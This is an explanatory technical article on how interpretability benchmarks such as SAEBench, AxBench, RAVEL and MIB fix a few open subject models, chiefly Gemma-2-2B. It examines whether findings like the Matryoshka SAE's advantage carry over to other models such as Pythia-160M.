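# Interpretability benchmarks standardized on a few open models, and what their scores measure

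## What the benchmarks compare, and why they fix the model

Interpretability research studies which quantities a trained neural network computes between input and output, and which of them matter for a given answer. Researchers have proposed many methods for doing this with language models, but until recently they mostly tested each new method in their own way, which made it hard to know whether it improved on earlier ones. An interpretability benchmark fixes a set of tasks, a scoring rule and one or more language models, and runs every method on them. The language model whose internals the methods have to explain or change is called the subject model.

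Four benchmarks have become common reference points. SAEBench scores sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal state into parts. RAVEL tests whether a method can change one fact about a thing, such as the country a city lies in, without changing other facts about it. AxBench compares ways of detecting a concept inside a model and of getting the model to write about it. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests how well methods locate the parts of a model that carry out a task. All four use a few open models, whose weights anyone can download, and Google's Gemma 2 family is often among them. A high score on Gemma 2 may therefore mean that a method works well in general or only that it works well on that family.

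### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it back. The running total is called the residual stream, and its values on a particular input are called activations. Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, has 26 layers and a residual stream of 2,304 numbers per token. Individual numbers in the stream seldom correspond to anything a person could name.

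Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to find a better set of units. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard form. An encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a longer vector $h$, and a decoder turns $h$ back into an approximation of $x$:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

The matrices $W_E$ and $W_D$ and the vectors $b_E$ and $b_D$ are what training adjusts, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each entry of $h$ is a latent (many papers call it a feature). A column of $W_D$ gives the latent's direction in the residual stream, so $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of the directions of those latents that are active, plus a constant. Training minimizes

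$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total activation of the latents, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the tradeoff between accuracy and sparsity. The decoder's columns have a fixed length, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking $h$ and lengthening the columns to match. Researchers want to keep L0, the average number of latents active on a token, small. But a count changes only in whole-number steps and has no useful gradient, so the basic loss uses the sum of activations instead.

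Most methods SAEBench compares are variations on this recipe. A TopK SAE keeps only the *k* largest latents for each token. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold below which a latent counts as off. A Matryoshka SAE learns broad and narrow concepts together in a nested dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues trained seven varieties with 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, at six levels of sparsity from roughly 20 to 640 active latents.

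A low loss does not show which variety of SAE is best. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE of unlimited width could in theory give every activation vector its own latent, reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1, and reveal nothing about the model. Evaluating SAEs therefore also requires testing what the latents detect and what happens when someone changes them.

### Interventions, circuits and steering

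A latent may activate on French cities without the model using it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change part of the model's internal state during a run and check whether the output changes. They could set a value to zero or add noise, but either may put the model in a state that no real text would produce. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) instead uses activation patching, which takes the replacement value from a counterfactual input, a second text that differs from the first in a chosen respect.

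One of their examples uses two addition problems: 17 + 25, where adding the last digits produces a carried one, and 30 + 47, where it does not. Suppose a method has picked out part of the residual stream as the place where the model stores the carry. The researcher runs the model on 30 + 47, copies the contents of that part, and pastes them into the run on 17 + 25. If the method was right, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. Any other answer means the method has picked the wrong place or an incomplete one. The score is the share of such pairs on which the model's answer matches the prediction.

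The choice of second input, the counterfactual, changes which task is tested. In a sentence where John gives an apple to Mary, replacing one name with a random name tests whether the model ranks "Mary" above the random name, which is a different task from producing "Mary". MIB therefore fixes the counterfactual for every example in advance, so that two methods' results cannot differ merely because they used different counterfactuals.

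A circuit is a larger claim of the same kind. Its nodes are model components, such as attention heads (which move information between tokens) and the feed-forward blocks between them. Its edges are the connections that carry one component's output to another. The circuit for a task is supposed to contain the components and connections the model uses to perform that task. To check, researchers patch everything outside the circuit with counterfactual values. The closer the model's behavior stays to normal, the better the circuit accounts for it.

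Steering has a more practical aim, which is to change what the model writes. The usual form adds a multiple of some direction $d$ to the activation at one layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

Here $h$ is the model's own activation, not the vector of latents, and $\alpha$ is the strength. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, gives a simple example. A Qwen model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team found a strongly active latent for Chinese text and suppressed its direction, and the model then answered in English. The direction need not come from an SAE. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) also obtains one by taking the average activation on texts that contain a concept and subtracting the average on texts that do not.

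### What a score belongs to

Each score on these benchmarks depends on the method, the subject model and the task. In SAEBench it also depends on the layer, because Karvonen and colleagues trained their SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a much smaller model that the research group EleutherAI released for scientific use. A statement that method A scores 0.80 and method B 0.70 leaves out the subject model, even though both scores depend on it.

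In this invented example of what can go wrong, two methods are run on the same task, first on model 1 and then on model 2. The last two rows are alternative outcomes for model 2.

| Invented scores | Method A | Method B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| Model 2, level difference | 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| Model 2, rank reversal | 0.60 | 0.65 | −0.05 |

With a level difference, both methods score lower on model 2, but A keeps its lead. Model 2 may be harder to interpret, or worse at the task, and anyone choosing between A and B can ignore the drop. With a rank reversal, A is better only on model 1, so the right choice depends on the model. Testing A alone on a second model cannot distinguish the two cases, because A scores 0.80 and then 0.60 in both. Averages can also hide the reversal, since A still averages 0.70 over the two models against 0.675 for B and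 would rank first on a leaderboard that showed only averages. In milder cases, A's lead shrinks on model 2 but does not vanish.

A lead on one model can also come from tuning. Each method has settings that someone must choose, such as the sparsity coefficient, learning rate, layer and steering strength. If researchers spent a month tuning A on model 1 but left B at its defaults, part of A's 0.80 comes from that tuning. With the same settings on model 2, A might well drop to 0.60 while B scores 0.65. These scores are the same as in the rank reversal, but the cause is different and requires a different experiment, which is to tune both methods on model 2 with equal effort and see whether A regains its lead.

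This worry is realistic because benchmarks are meant partly for tuning. The web page accompanying *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) lists tuning training settings among the benchmark's uses, but advises anyone who proposes a new kind of SAE to check several layers and sparsities. The other benchmarks also include precautions. Wu and colleagues pick the steering strength on half of the instructions for each concept and score on the other half. Mueller and colleagues provide separate data for tuning and keep a private test set, which for one task contains names and objects that are not in the public test data.

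The held-out tests use new questions but no new models. A method adjusted to Gemma-2-2B on the public examples will run on Gemma-2-2B again in the private test, so any part of its score that came from fitting that model will remain. Mueller and colleagues raise a version of this problem in a footnote, warning that work on the same few tasks can turn into hill-climbing on a narrow range of cases. They suggest that researchers could verify earlier advances on new models and tasks.

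### Why the model stays the same

Benchmarks fix the model mainly because scores from different models would not be comparable. One SAEBench metric measures how far a classifier's accuracy falls when the researcher switches off the latents most relevant to its class. A classifier that starts at 95 percent on one model has much further to fall than one that starts at, say, 65 percent on another, whatever the quality of the SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues therefore caution that most of their metrics are for comparing different SAEs on the same model. Fixing the model removes this source of variation, but results from a single model can't show how much scores would vary across models.

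Computing time is also a reason to use few models. Karvonen and colleagues wanted a full evaluation to take no more than one to two hours for each SAE. On a consumer graphics card, an Nvidia RTX 3090, they measured about 110 minutes for an SAE with 16,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, after about two and a half hours of one-time preparation. (Their text also gives 65 minutes, which matches the total without the 45-minute RAVEL test.) Seven varieties at three widths and six sparsities make 126 SAEs per model. At 110 minutes each, scoring them would take around 231 hours on that card, or nearly ten days, and wider SAEs can take longer. Each SAE must also first be trained on 500 million tokens. Adding a third subject model would mean training and scoring another 126 SAEs.

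The model must also be able to do the task. If it cannot add, it has no mechanism for addition, and a method that finds none has not failed. Mueller and colleagues report how often each of their four models gets each task right. GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that interpretability researchers have studied heavily, correctly completes 92 percent of the sentences about who received the apple but gets no additions right and only 6 percent of simple multiple-choice questions. Qwen-2.5-0.5B gets 99 percent of the sentences and 30 percent of the additions. Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta, gets 95 percent of the additions but, oddly, only 69 percent of the sentences. The same limit affected SAEBench's test of removing knowledge from a model, because Gemma-2-2B did well enough on only one of the existing question sets to have knowledge worth removing.

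So a benchmark's tasks may not carry over to another model, even a capable one. When Mueller and colleagues compared methods for finding circuits, they left Gemma and Qwen out of the arithmetic task because both models split numbers into single digits, which would have changed the form of the task.

### The supply of published SAEs

The last reason is more practical. Training SAEs for every layer of a model takes a lot of compute, so most researchers use SAEs that somebody else has published. If a model has none, they have to train their own before they can start. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a suite of JumpReLU SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, with widths from 16,000 to a million latents. Llama Scope, released the same year, provides a similar suite for Llama-3.1-8B.

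These benchmarks use publicly released SAEs. AxBench uses Gemma Scope for its SAEs and takes its list of test concepts from it. MIB uses Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, and reports no SAE results for Qwen-2.5-0.5B. Karvonen and colleagues trained their own suite of SAEs, but they also scored Gemma Scope on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

| Benchmark | Subject models | SAEs used |
|---|---|---|
| SAEBench | Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M | Its own suite for both models; Gemma Scope for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B |
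| RAVEL | Llama2-7B at first; later Gemma-2-2B within SAEBench, and Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B within MIB | SAEBench's suite; Gemma Scope and Llama Scope within MIB |
| AxBench | Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, both instruction-tuned | Gemma Scope |
| MIB | Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, GPT-2 Small | Gemma Scope and Llama Scope |

Gemma 2 is the model family the four benchmarks have in common. RAVEL (Huang et al., 2024) started with Llama2-7B, but SAEBench and MIB have since applied its test to Gemma-2-2B. Only one of the four uses Pythia as a reference model. The versions of Gemma 2 and the number of layers vary between benchmarks. AxBench uses instruction-tuned versions in two sizes, at two layers each, while SAEBench trained its own SAEs on one layer of Gemma-2-2B.

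Agreement between the benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. If SAEs do badly on Gemma-2-2B in both AxBench and MIB, the agreement has some value because the two teams used different tests. But they used the same model and suite of SAEs, and a peculiarity of either could affect both results.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind published a newer suite, *Gemma Scope 2*, which covers the successor family Gemma 3 in sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Producing it required storing about 110 petabytes of data. According to the team's more technical post, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the suite has SAEs for every layer of all ten models (five sizes, each in a plain and an instruction-tuned version). The team also says there that it has made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, though it hopes the suite will be useful to others. *Qwen-Scope* followed in May 2026,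 with 14 groups of SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, again at every layer.

Individual studies have adopted these suites faster than the benchmarks' published comparisons have. AxBench and MIB lag because the papers that introduced them date from early 2025, before either suite existed. SAEBench's page still named only Gemma 2 and Pythia models in April 2026. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), a study of the descriptions that language models write for latents, uses Gemma Scope 2 on three sizes of Gemma 3 and repeats its main analysis on Llama-3.1-8B with Llama Scope. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses published transcoders, relatives of SAEs that imitate a feed-forward block, for Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports scores under SAEBench's metric names for SAEs on Qwen3-8B, so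 the tests do not require Gemma.

Recent papers still use Gemma-2-2B, partly because SAEBench already provides baselines for it. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) compares its new training method with older ones on that model, and *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) works on layer 12, the layer SAEBench chose. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) counts 252 SAEs in SAEBench's suite, half of them on Gemma-2-2B, and some come with checkpoints from partway through training. *Shaped SAEs* compares its own SAEs, trained on 28.7 million tokens, with SAEBench checkpoints saved at about 30 million. Using another model would probably have meant training those baselines too. Each paper that adds results for Gemma-2-2B makes the model slightly more convenient for the next paper.

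Moving to the new suites would not be enough to separate the effect of the method from that of the model. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind changed the SAE training as well as the model, adding a version of the Matryoshka loss and a penalty on latents that are active too often. Qwen-Scope uses TopK SAEs that keep 50 or 100 latents per token. If SAEs scored higher on Gemma 3 than on Gemma 2, the cause could be the newer model or the newer training. A smaller version of this problem arises even on one model. Karvonen and colleagues warn that Gemma Scope and their own SAEBench suite are not directly comparable because the training data and the amount of training differ. A clean test needs SAEs trained the same way on at least two models, as in the SAEBench suite.

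## SAEBench: a result on Gemma-2-2B that did not appear on Pythia-160M

Karvonen and colleagues trained the same set of 126 SAEs on each of their two models to check whether the best kind of SAE on one was also the best on the other. They kept the training text, its order, the learning rate and the batch size the same. On Gemma-2-2B, the Matryoshka SAE did best on most of the tests of whether an SAE separates concepts. On Pythia-160M, its advantage on one of those tests disappeared.

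### The suite and its metrics

The suite contains three other varieties besides the ReLU, TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active latents than others. Gated SAEs compute whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it activates. P-anneal starts with the usual sparsity penalty and gradually makes it behave more like a count of active latents.

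The six target values of L0 are 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. Researchers can target a value directly with TopK-type SAEs, but the other types only come close to it, because researchers set a penalty and then measure the resulting sparsity. Many of the scores rise or fall with L0, so one SAE might score better than another only because it is more or less sparse.

SAEBench reports eight metrics.

| Metric | What it measures | What the subject model has to supply |
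|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation | Only its own predictions |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model's description of a latent predicts which texts activate it | No particular concept |
| Sparse probing | How accurately a classifier detects a labeled concept from one latent, or a few | Concepts such as profession, topic or language |
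| Feature absorption | How much of a general concept has moved into latents for narrower ones | The first letters of words |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few latents stops a classifier from using a misleading cue | Profession and gender, product type and sentiment |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing one class's latents harms only that class's classifier | Professions and product types |
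| RAVEL | Whether swapping latents changes one fact about an entity and leaves others alone | Facts about cities and Nobel laureates |
| Unlearning | How far suppressing latents removes hazardous biology knowledge without harming other knowledge | Correct answers to biology questions |

Loss recovered and automated interpretability can be measured on whatever latents an SAE has. The other six metrics test for concepts that researchers chose in advance, so they only work on a model that represents those concepts.

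### Removing a misleading cue

SCR automates SHIFT, a technique in which a person removes a bias from a classifier by switching off some of an SAE's latents. Karvonen and colleagues train a classifier on the subject model's activations for short biographies, using only those of male professors and female nurses. The classifier can then succeed by detecting profession, gender or a mixture of the two.

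SAEBench tests the profession classifier on a balanced set that also contains female professors and male nurses. A classifier that relied only on gender would get half of these right. SAEBench then trains another classifier to predict gender and uses it to rank the SAE's latents by how much each one contributes to that prediction. It sets the top latents to zero (20 in the main results) and runs the original classifier again without retraining it. If the SAE represents gender in a few latents separate from those for profession, this should remove the gender information and leave the profession information, so the classifier's accuracy should rise.

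The score is the share of the possible improvement that the SAE delivers:

$$S_{\mathrm{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\mathrm{abl}} - A_{\mathrm{base}}}{A_{\mathrm{oracle}} - A_{\mathrm{base}}}$$

Here $A_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy on the balanced set, $A_{\mathrm{abl}}$ is its accuracy after the latents are removed (ablated), and $A_{\mathrm{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on profession directly. Suppose the biased classifier gets 60 percent right and the direct one 90 percent. If removing 20 latents raises the biased classifier to 72 percent, the score is 0.12 / 0.30 = 0.40. An SAE whose gender latents also carry information about profession would score lower, possibly below zero, because zeroing them removes both.

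Karvonen and colleagues use four pairs of professions and four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews. For the product pairs, the misleading cue is whether the review is positive.

### Feature absorption and the Matryoshka SAE

Sparsity makes SAEs readable, but it can also cause feature absorption, in which the latent for a general concept stays off in a specific case that another latent covers. Karvonen and colleagues use the example of an SAE with one latent for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should activate on "short". But because "short" always starts with S, the SAE can use one fewer active latent by building the S direction into the "short" latent and leaving the general one off. Anyone who looked at the texts that activate the general latent would probably label it "starts with S" and miss that it excludes "short". Absorption can arise wherever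 one concept implies another, as pig implies mammal.

To measure absorption, Karvonen and colleagues train a classifier on the model's raw activations to find a direction for each first letter. They then find the SAE's main latents for that letter and look for words on which those latents contribute too little of that direction and other latents supply it instead. Suppose that on "short" the main S latents contribute one unit of the S direction and the "short" latent contributes three. The absorption score for that word is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. Words without absorption count as zero, and the metric is the average over all words whose first letter the raw-activation classifier gets right.

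Matryoshka SAEs change the training loss so that absorption costs something. The name comes from Russian nesting dolls. The latents have a fixed order, and the SAE has to reconstruct the activation several times, using only the first few thousand latents, then a longer stretch, then all of them. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, describes a version with 32,768 latents and three nested dictionaries. Leaving out a term that deals with latents that never activate, its loss is

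$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{m} \rVert_2^2, \qquad m \in \{2048,\ 8192,\ 32768\}$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone. Suppose "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 latents and "short" comes later. If the general latent stays off on "short", the smallest dictionary loses the S direction for that word and its error goes up. The "short" latent can't make up the loss, because the smallest dictionary does not include it. Training therefore pushes the general latent to stay on.

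Bussmann et al., in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, found that Matryoshka SAEs had less absorption but slightly worse reconstruction. The training may not fully prevent absorption. A commenter on the Alignment Forum, where Karvonen and colleagues announced SAEBench, pointed out that the argument for it depends on a narrow SAE reconstructing the general concepts perfectly, and doubted that it does.

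### The ranking on Gemma-2-2B

Karvonen and colleagues report that in the usual range of sparsity (L0 between about 40 and 200), Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics on Gemma-2-2B: absorption, SCR, TPP, RAVEL and sparse probing. They put the margin on absorption and SCR at 30 to 40 percent. On reconstruction at low L0, Matryoshka SAEs came fifth of seven, behind BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs and ahead of P-anneal and ReLU.

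The sparse probing result is weaker than the other four. In their March 2025 update, Karvonen and colleagues list Matryoshka SAEs as best on four metrics and only "near best" on sparse probing, although they still give the number as five in the heading above the list. ReLU SAEs with more than 200 active latents had the highest sparse probing scores. Most sparse probing scores also fall in a narrow band, so the metric separates the SAE varieties poorly.

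The Matryoshka lead also depends on width. It is clearest at 65,000 latents and, according to the update, may shrink or vanish in smaller SAEs. For most other varieties, SCR gets worse as the SAE gets wider, but for Matryoshka SAEs it generally improves. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that wide SAEs split a concept such as gender into many narrow latents, so removing 20 of them leaves much of the concept intact. To check whether 20 latents was too small a share of a wide SAE, they removed more and found the same decline.

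Random variation in the test is unlikely to explain a lead of this size. Chanin ran SAEBench five times with different random seeds on one Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents. With 20 latents removed, its SCR score averaged 0.263 with a standard deviation of 0.008. By his formula, two SAEs scored once each must differ by 3.93 standard deviations, about 0.03 here, for the difference to be reliable at the 95 percent level. A 30 percent lead over a score of 0.263 would be about 0.08.

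That threshold does not cover variation from training the SAE, which can matter more. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, each from three random starting points. On SCR with 5, 10 or 50 latents removed, a different SAE scored highest from each starting point. This suggests that small SCR gaps between similar SAEs mean little. It does not overturn SAEBench's ranking, because these four SAEs were much more alike than a Matryoshka SAE and a TopK SAE are.

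Changing how SAEs are trained can also reverse a ranking on the same model. In the first version of SAEBench, released in December 2024, ReLU SAEs appeared to show less absorption than the others. Karvonen and colleagues then trained them with a better recipe, and ReLU SAEs showed the most absorption of any variety. The researchers believe the earlier result came from a large number of dead latents, which never activate. If they had changed the subject model at the same time, the reversal could easily have looked like an effect of the model.

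### What changed on Pythia-160M

In the one paragraph of the SAEBench paper that compares results with Pythia-160M, Karvonen and colleagues say that the reconstruction trends were consistent across the two models, but that SCR, TPP, sparse probing and absorption showed substantially different patterns. The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs on SCR did not appear on Pythia. The paper plots the Pythia scores separately for each SAE width, but the text gives no margin and does not say that another variety took the lead. The reported change is therefore the loss of an advantage, which is milder than a rank reversal.

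According to SAEBench, the result did not appear on Pythia-160M because small models represent the relevant concepts weakly. The metrics assume that the subject model robustly represents spelling, professions and demographic traits, and a model with 160 million parameters may not. SAEBench therefore focuses on Gemma-2-2B, which it considers closer to real-world use.

An advantage that exists on one model but not on another is a method-by-model interaction, whatever its cause. Weak concepts could be one cause. Anyone choosing an SAE needs to know whether the cause lies in the test or in the SAEs. If the test can't detect the benefit on Pythia, Matryoshka SAEs may still be the better choice for small models. If the benefit is absent there, BatchTopK would be the better choice, at least if its lead in reconstruction also holds on Pythia.

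The SCR formula gives a rough idea of how weakly represented concepts would affect the score. In these invented figures, the second model represents profession so weakly that even the direct classifier reaches only 70 percent accuracy.

| Invented accuracies | Biased classifier | Direct classifier | After removal, SAE A | After removal, SAE B | SCR of A | SCR of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong concepts | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
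| Weak concepts | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

A leads by 0.10 on both models because the formula divides by the room for improvement. But on the weak model, that lead is a difference of only one percentage point in accuracy. An error of one point in A's measured accuracy shifts its score by 0.03 on the strong model and 0.10 on the weak one. Weak concepts therefore make SCR noisier without removing a proportional advantage. The paper's explanation requires either that the noise on Pythia is large enough to hide the lead, or that Pythia's concepts are so poorly formed that no SAE can isolate them.

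If the cause is noise, the order of the varieties on Pythia would change between sparsities and between repeated runs, and averaging over more runs should bring back the Matryoshka lead. If Pythia instead lacks the kind of hierarchy that a Matryoshka SAE exploits, repeated runs should converge on a tie. Comparing the direct classifier's accuracy on the two models would also help distinguish these possibilities, because the paper's explanation implies that accuracy is clearly lower on Pythia.

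The agreement on reconstruction fits the paper's explanation, since reconstruction needs no labeled concepts. But we would also see this agreement if Matryoshka SAEs gained nothing on Pythia, because they are expected to improve only the concept-based metrics.

Some later measurements suggest that a model's small size isn't enough to make SCR useless. Chanin scored one published SAE on GPT-2 Small, which is about the size of Pythia-160M, and one on Llama-3.1-8B. With 10 latents removed, the GPT-2 SAE scored 0.128 and the Llama SAE 0.121, with standard deviations of 0.005 and 0.006. SCR was about as repeatable on the small model as on one more than fifty times its size. These SAEs differ in layer and training, so we can't tell from the scores which variety is best. GPT-2 Small may also represent professions better than Pythia-160M does. Still, if size alone were the problem, I would expect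 GPT-2 Small's score to be much noisier or lower.

SCR may also rank SAEs more accurately on some models than on others. Chanin tested this on synthetic activations built from 16,384 known directions, so he could compare each SAE's latents with the true directions. Across 35 SAEs of five types, the rank correlation between SCR with 10 latents removed and true quality was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. He then changed the synthetic model and trained five new SAEs on each version. The correlation was 0.90 when activation strengths varied more widely, 0.30 when concepts occurred half as often, and −0.10 when they occurred 1.5 times as often.

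With only five SAEs, a correlation of 0.90 means the two rankings differ by one swap of adjacent SAEs, and a random ranking would do at least that well one time in 24. Chanin acknowledges that the spread mixes real differences between models with sampling noise. Even so, the result raises the possibility that the Matryoshka lead disappeared because SCR tracks quality less well on Pythia.

Chanin also advises researchers to stop using SCR and TPP. A perfect SAE, built from the true directions, scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. On Gemma-2-2B, the SCR score of a BatchTopK SAE with 50 active latents fell by 0.065 per billion training tokens, while that of the matching Matryoshka SAE rose by 0.005. Chanin treats the decline as a fault in the metric, because training should improve an SAE. But absorption may get worse as BatchTopK training goes on, in which case the falling score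 reflects a real problem. Either way, the size of the Matryoshka SAE's lead depends partly on when training stops.

If Chanin is right about SCR and TPP, the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B comes mainly from absorption and RAVEL, with some from sparse probing. It would then matter less that their SCR lead did not appear on Pythia-160M, because the lead on Gemma would have been weak evidence anyway. But the absorption and sparse probing results also differed on Pythia.

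Besides differing in size, the two models come from different developers and were trained on different data. The SAEs sit at layer 8 of 12 in Pythia-160M and layer 12 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B, so they are relatively later in Pythia. An SAE with 65,536 latents is also about 85 times as wide as Pythia's residual stream of 768 numbers, but only 28 times as wide as Gemma's. This difference in relative width is unlikely to explain the missing result on Pythia, since the Matryoshka lead on Gemma grew with width.

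Focusing on Gemma-2-2B therefore assumes that its ranking would hold for larger models and other families, and that Pythia is the exception because it is small. This is reasonable for researchers who mostly study larger models. With only two models, though, the results are equally consistent with Gemma being the exception. Karvonen and colleagues caution that SAEs may behave differently across model sizes, architectures and layers, but the paper's abstract states the Matryoshka advantage without naming a model.

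### Gemma Scope at two model sizes

Karvonen and colleagues ran their Gemma Scope tests at three layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In both models, wider SAEs scored better on reconstruction and automated interpretability but worse on absorption, SCR and TPP. Sparse probing scores were higher at later layers in both models.

These runs suggest that the effects of width are not unique to the 2B model. They can't show whether the ranking of SAE varieties holds, because every Gemma Scope SAE in the comparison is a JumpReLU SAE. The two models also belong to the same family, so the results might not carry over to Llama or Qwen.

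The scores varied substantially between layers of the same model, most of all on unlearning. For that test, the researchers find latents that activate often on hazardous biology text and rarely on Wikipedia text, and set them to negative values whenever they activate. They keep only the settings that preserve more than 99 percent accuracy on unrelated subjects, and report the lowest biology accuracy among those. SAEs of every width scored near zero on unlearning at the last layer tested, which was layer 19 of the 2B model and layer 31 of the 9B model. Comparing SAE varieties at those layers alone would probably have shown no difference. Since SAEBench's main suite covers one layer per model, the choice of layer could explain some of the difference between Gemma and Pythia.

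The unlearning test also depends on what the model knows, because it counts only questions that the model answers correctly in every ordering of the options. This rule left a shortage of usable question sets for Gemma-2-2B. Anyone can verify this limit by checking the model's answers before using an SAE. The claim that Pythia represents professions weakly needs the same kind of check.

### Later runs on other models

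Later studies have run parts of SAEBench on more models, but the ones discussed here do not repeat the Matryoshka comparison. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a similar design. They trained 30 SAEs on each of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B, 90 in total. Each set of 30 covered five varieties (BatchTopK, Gated, JumpReLU, ReLU and TopK) at six sparsities, all with 16,000 latents.

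A study tested whether SAEs that score higher on SAEBench's automated interpretability metric also steer better on AxBench's test. For each model, it compared all 435 possible pairs of SAEs and counted how often the two scores favored the same one. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree, was 0.22 on Gemma-2-2B (265 pairs agreed), 0.31 on Gemma-2-9B and 0.46 on Qwen-2.5-3B (317 pairs agreed).

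With 30 SAEs, chance alone often gives coefficients up to about 0.25, so a researcher with only the Gemma-2-2B result might conclude that interpretability barely predicts steering. The Qwen result is much harder to attribute to chance. But the two models' coefficients differ by 0.24, only about 1.3 standard errors, which is weak evidence of a real difference. Sparsity seemed to matter more than the model. The coefficient was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs and −0.22 among those with about 520 active latents, although each group had only 15 SAEs.

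*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) makes a smaller change to the subject model by deleting half of Gemma-2-2B's weights. At layer 6, deleting the smallest weights cut the SCR score with 10 latents removed from 0.239 to 0.086 (64 percent). The share of the activations' variance that the SAE explained fell only from 0.871 to 0.777 (11 percent), and the absorption score did not change. Wanda, a more careful pruning method, reduced SCR only to 0.183. SCR can therefore drop sharply on a pruned version of the same model while reconstruction stays fairly good, much as the two kinds of metric diverged on Pythia. These results do not show whether pruning would change the ranking of the SAE varieties.

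SAEBench's scores have become a standard for judging other benchmarks. *CE-Bench* (2025) tests its interpretability score by comparing it with SAEBench's published scores for 48 SAEs. If some of those scores reflect a particular subject model, a new benchmark that agrees with them may share their bias.

SAEBench's code is one obstacle to running the full comparison on other models. Chanin notes that its RAVEL test has entities and prompts fixed for Gemma-2-2B, so he had to leave it out for GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.1-8B. Cost is less of an obstacle. Adam Karvonen, a lead author on the SAEBench paper, estimated on LessWrong that training six SAEs with 16,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B for 200 million tokens costs about one dollar. At that rate, a Matryoshka set and a BatchTopK set on another model of that size would cost around two dollars. SCR took six minutes per SAE plus 22 minutes of setup on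 the graphics card used in the paper, or 94 minutes for all twelve. A convincing test would cost more, since it would need SAEs with 65,000 latents, where the lead on Gemma was clearest, and several training runs of each.

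## Scores on untrained models as a control

Before training, a language model's weights are random, so it has not learned to represent professions, languages or spelling rules. If an SAE trained on its activations still scores well on a benchmark, the score must come from something other than learned concepts, such as regularities in the text. Running a metric on an untrained model therefore shows how high an SAE can score without learned concepts to find.

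That amount is often well above chance. Even an untrained model gives each token its own vector, which the residual stream carries up through the layers. An SAE can use one latent for the "dentist" vector. That latent will then help pick out biographies of dentists, although nothing in the model connects the word with a profession.

### Automated interpretability on randomized models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on five Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions. One was the model's published state before training, known as step 0. For the other two, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either throughout the model or everywhere except in the matrices that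 turn tokens into vectors and back. Their negative control kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

The researchers trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on 100 million tokens and sampled 100 latents from each SAE. Llama-3.1-70B wrote a description of each latent from texts that activated it. In a test called fuzzing, the same model then saw passages with some tokens highlighted and judged, from the description alone, whether the highlighted tokens were the ones that activated the latent. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly highlighted example above an incorrectly highlighted one, so guessing gives 0.5.

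The scores for trained and randomized models were similar at every model size, and much closer to each other than to the negative control. The metric also did little to separate good SAEs from bad ones. On Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues trained some very small SAEs, with only four active latents per token and a latent count twice the residual stream's dimension instead of the usual 64 times. These SAEs were clearly worse at reconstruction than the usual ones but had similar interpretability scores. The metric can detect severe failures, since SAEs trained on only a million tokens scored much lower at later layers.

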